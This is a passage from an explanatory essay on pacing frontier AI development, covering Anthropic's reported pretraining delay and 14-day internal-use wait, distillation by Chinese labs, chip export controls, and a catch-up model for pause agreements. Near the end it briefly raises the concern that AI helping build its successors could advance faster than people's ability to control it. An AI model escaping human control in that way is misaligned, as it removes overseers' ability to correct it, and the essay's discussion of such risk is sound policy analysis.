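In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead.

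Roger Dearnaley, a reader, commented under that post that Anthropic could delay partly because it and OpenAI had made distillation much harder, so they worried less about Chinese labs catching up. This fits the order of events, since Anthropic had reported better defences in October, and it would also fit Armstrong and colleagues' result that a lab with a longer lead can be more cautious. But Amodei did not give this reason, and the summer's incidents had given every lab cause to slow down. Another reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would use the time for later stages of training, which outsiders can't check.

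The delay matters much less for the arrival of dangerous AI than for Anthropic's lead. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimates it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay with the models they already have. The estimate counts only lost time, not whether the delay achieves its purposes of making the company's next model safer and its weights harder to steal.

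Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models. This directly limits the private use that copying encourages. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

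| Wait before a new model can help with research | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day promise was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless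 (Häggström, 2026).

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep Chinese labs behind. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls, and that people mistake the distillers' progress for proof that the controls don't work. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model and published its own, the others can learn freely from the published model.

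Anthropic says that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, and concludes that distillation makes chip controls more necessary. Distillation can reduce a lab's need for chips without removing it, because another model's answers replace only part of the computing that the lab needs. An Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 therefore recommends both tightening the controls and stopping distillation, to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest.

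In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that computing matters more than a lead of a few months. If China can distil American models or steal their weights, Parrack writes, that lead is "functionally illusory". America's advantage in computing, about nine to one, is harder to copy. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own computing and use much of the rest for safety and security.

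Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might cause little delay, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The main weakness of the argument is that American computing is divided among competing companies. If China pooled its chips, the gap between the largest projects would be narrower than nine to one.

### Whether followers slow down with the leader

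Any agreement among American labs to slow down has to account for Chinese labs that keep going. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Distillation seems to make the problem worse, since followers can keep learning from models already on sale while the leaders wait.

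The opposing view is that followers who depend on leaders will slow down when the leaders do. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if non-American releases depend enough on publicly available American models, action by American labs alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement and take effect sooner. The writer calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each non-American release depends on American models.

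Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives this argument a mathematical form. A follower advances through its own research at a speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. This second kind of progress, which Gan calls diffusion, fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops completely when the gap is G, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

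months. The table applies this to a follower that is six months behind and was keeping pace until the leader stopped.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from the leader | Time to catch up | Time to catch up if the leader also stops all copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 30 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 60 months |

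The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer the leader can safely stop. The argument in *America First* therefore has some merit, and stopping distillation strengthens it. A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. But anyone who stole the leader's weights would catch up at once.

Gan attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to diffusion. Gan did not measure this share, but calculated it as the value that would make a six-month gap consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. Diffusion also includes published research and ideas that travel with staff, which an agreement would not necessarily cut off. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking instead how the gap would change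 if American labs slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, people and data, and how much from American sources such as distillation, smuggled chips and stolen research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and blames both chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot's forecast that its releases could slow to one a year or fewer also depends on losing access to foreign computing. Because the two restrictions arrived at about the same time, a wider gap would be evidence that Chinese labs depend on America, but it wouldn't show whether they depend more on its models or its chips.

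The essay's proposal has another limit. According to the essay, labs could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. That would leave distillers with less to copy and protect the American lead, but it would not address Amodei's fear that AI which helps build its own successors will advance faster than people's ability to control it.

If both countries agreed to pause, copying would affect how quickly one of them could profit from cheating. Gan estimates that a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Because computing power would keep growing, a follower that resumed work two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter cheating would be worth its cost to the two countries only until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring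 cost half as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, which is a reason to keep chip controls during a pause. Blocking distillation also helps, since a cheating follower would then have to rely more on its own research.
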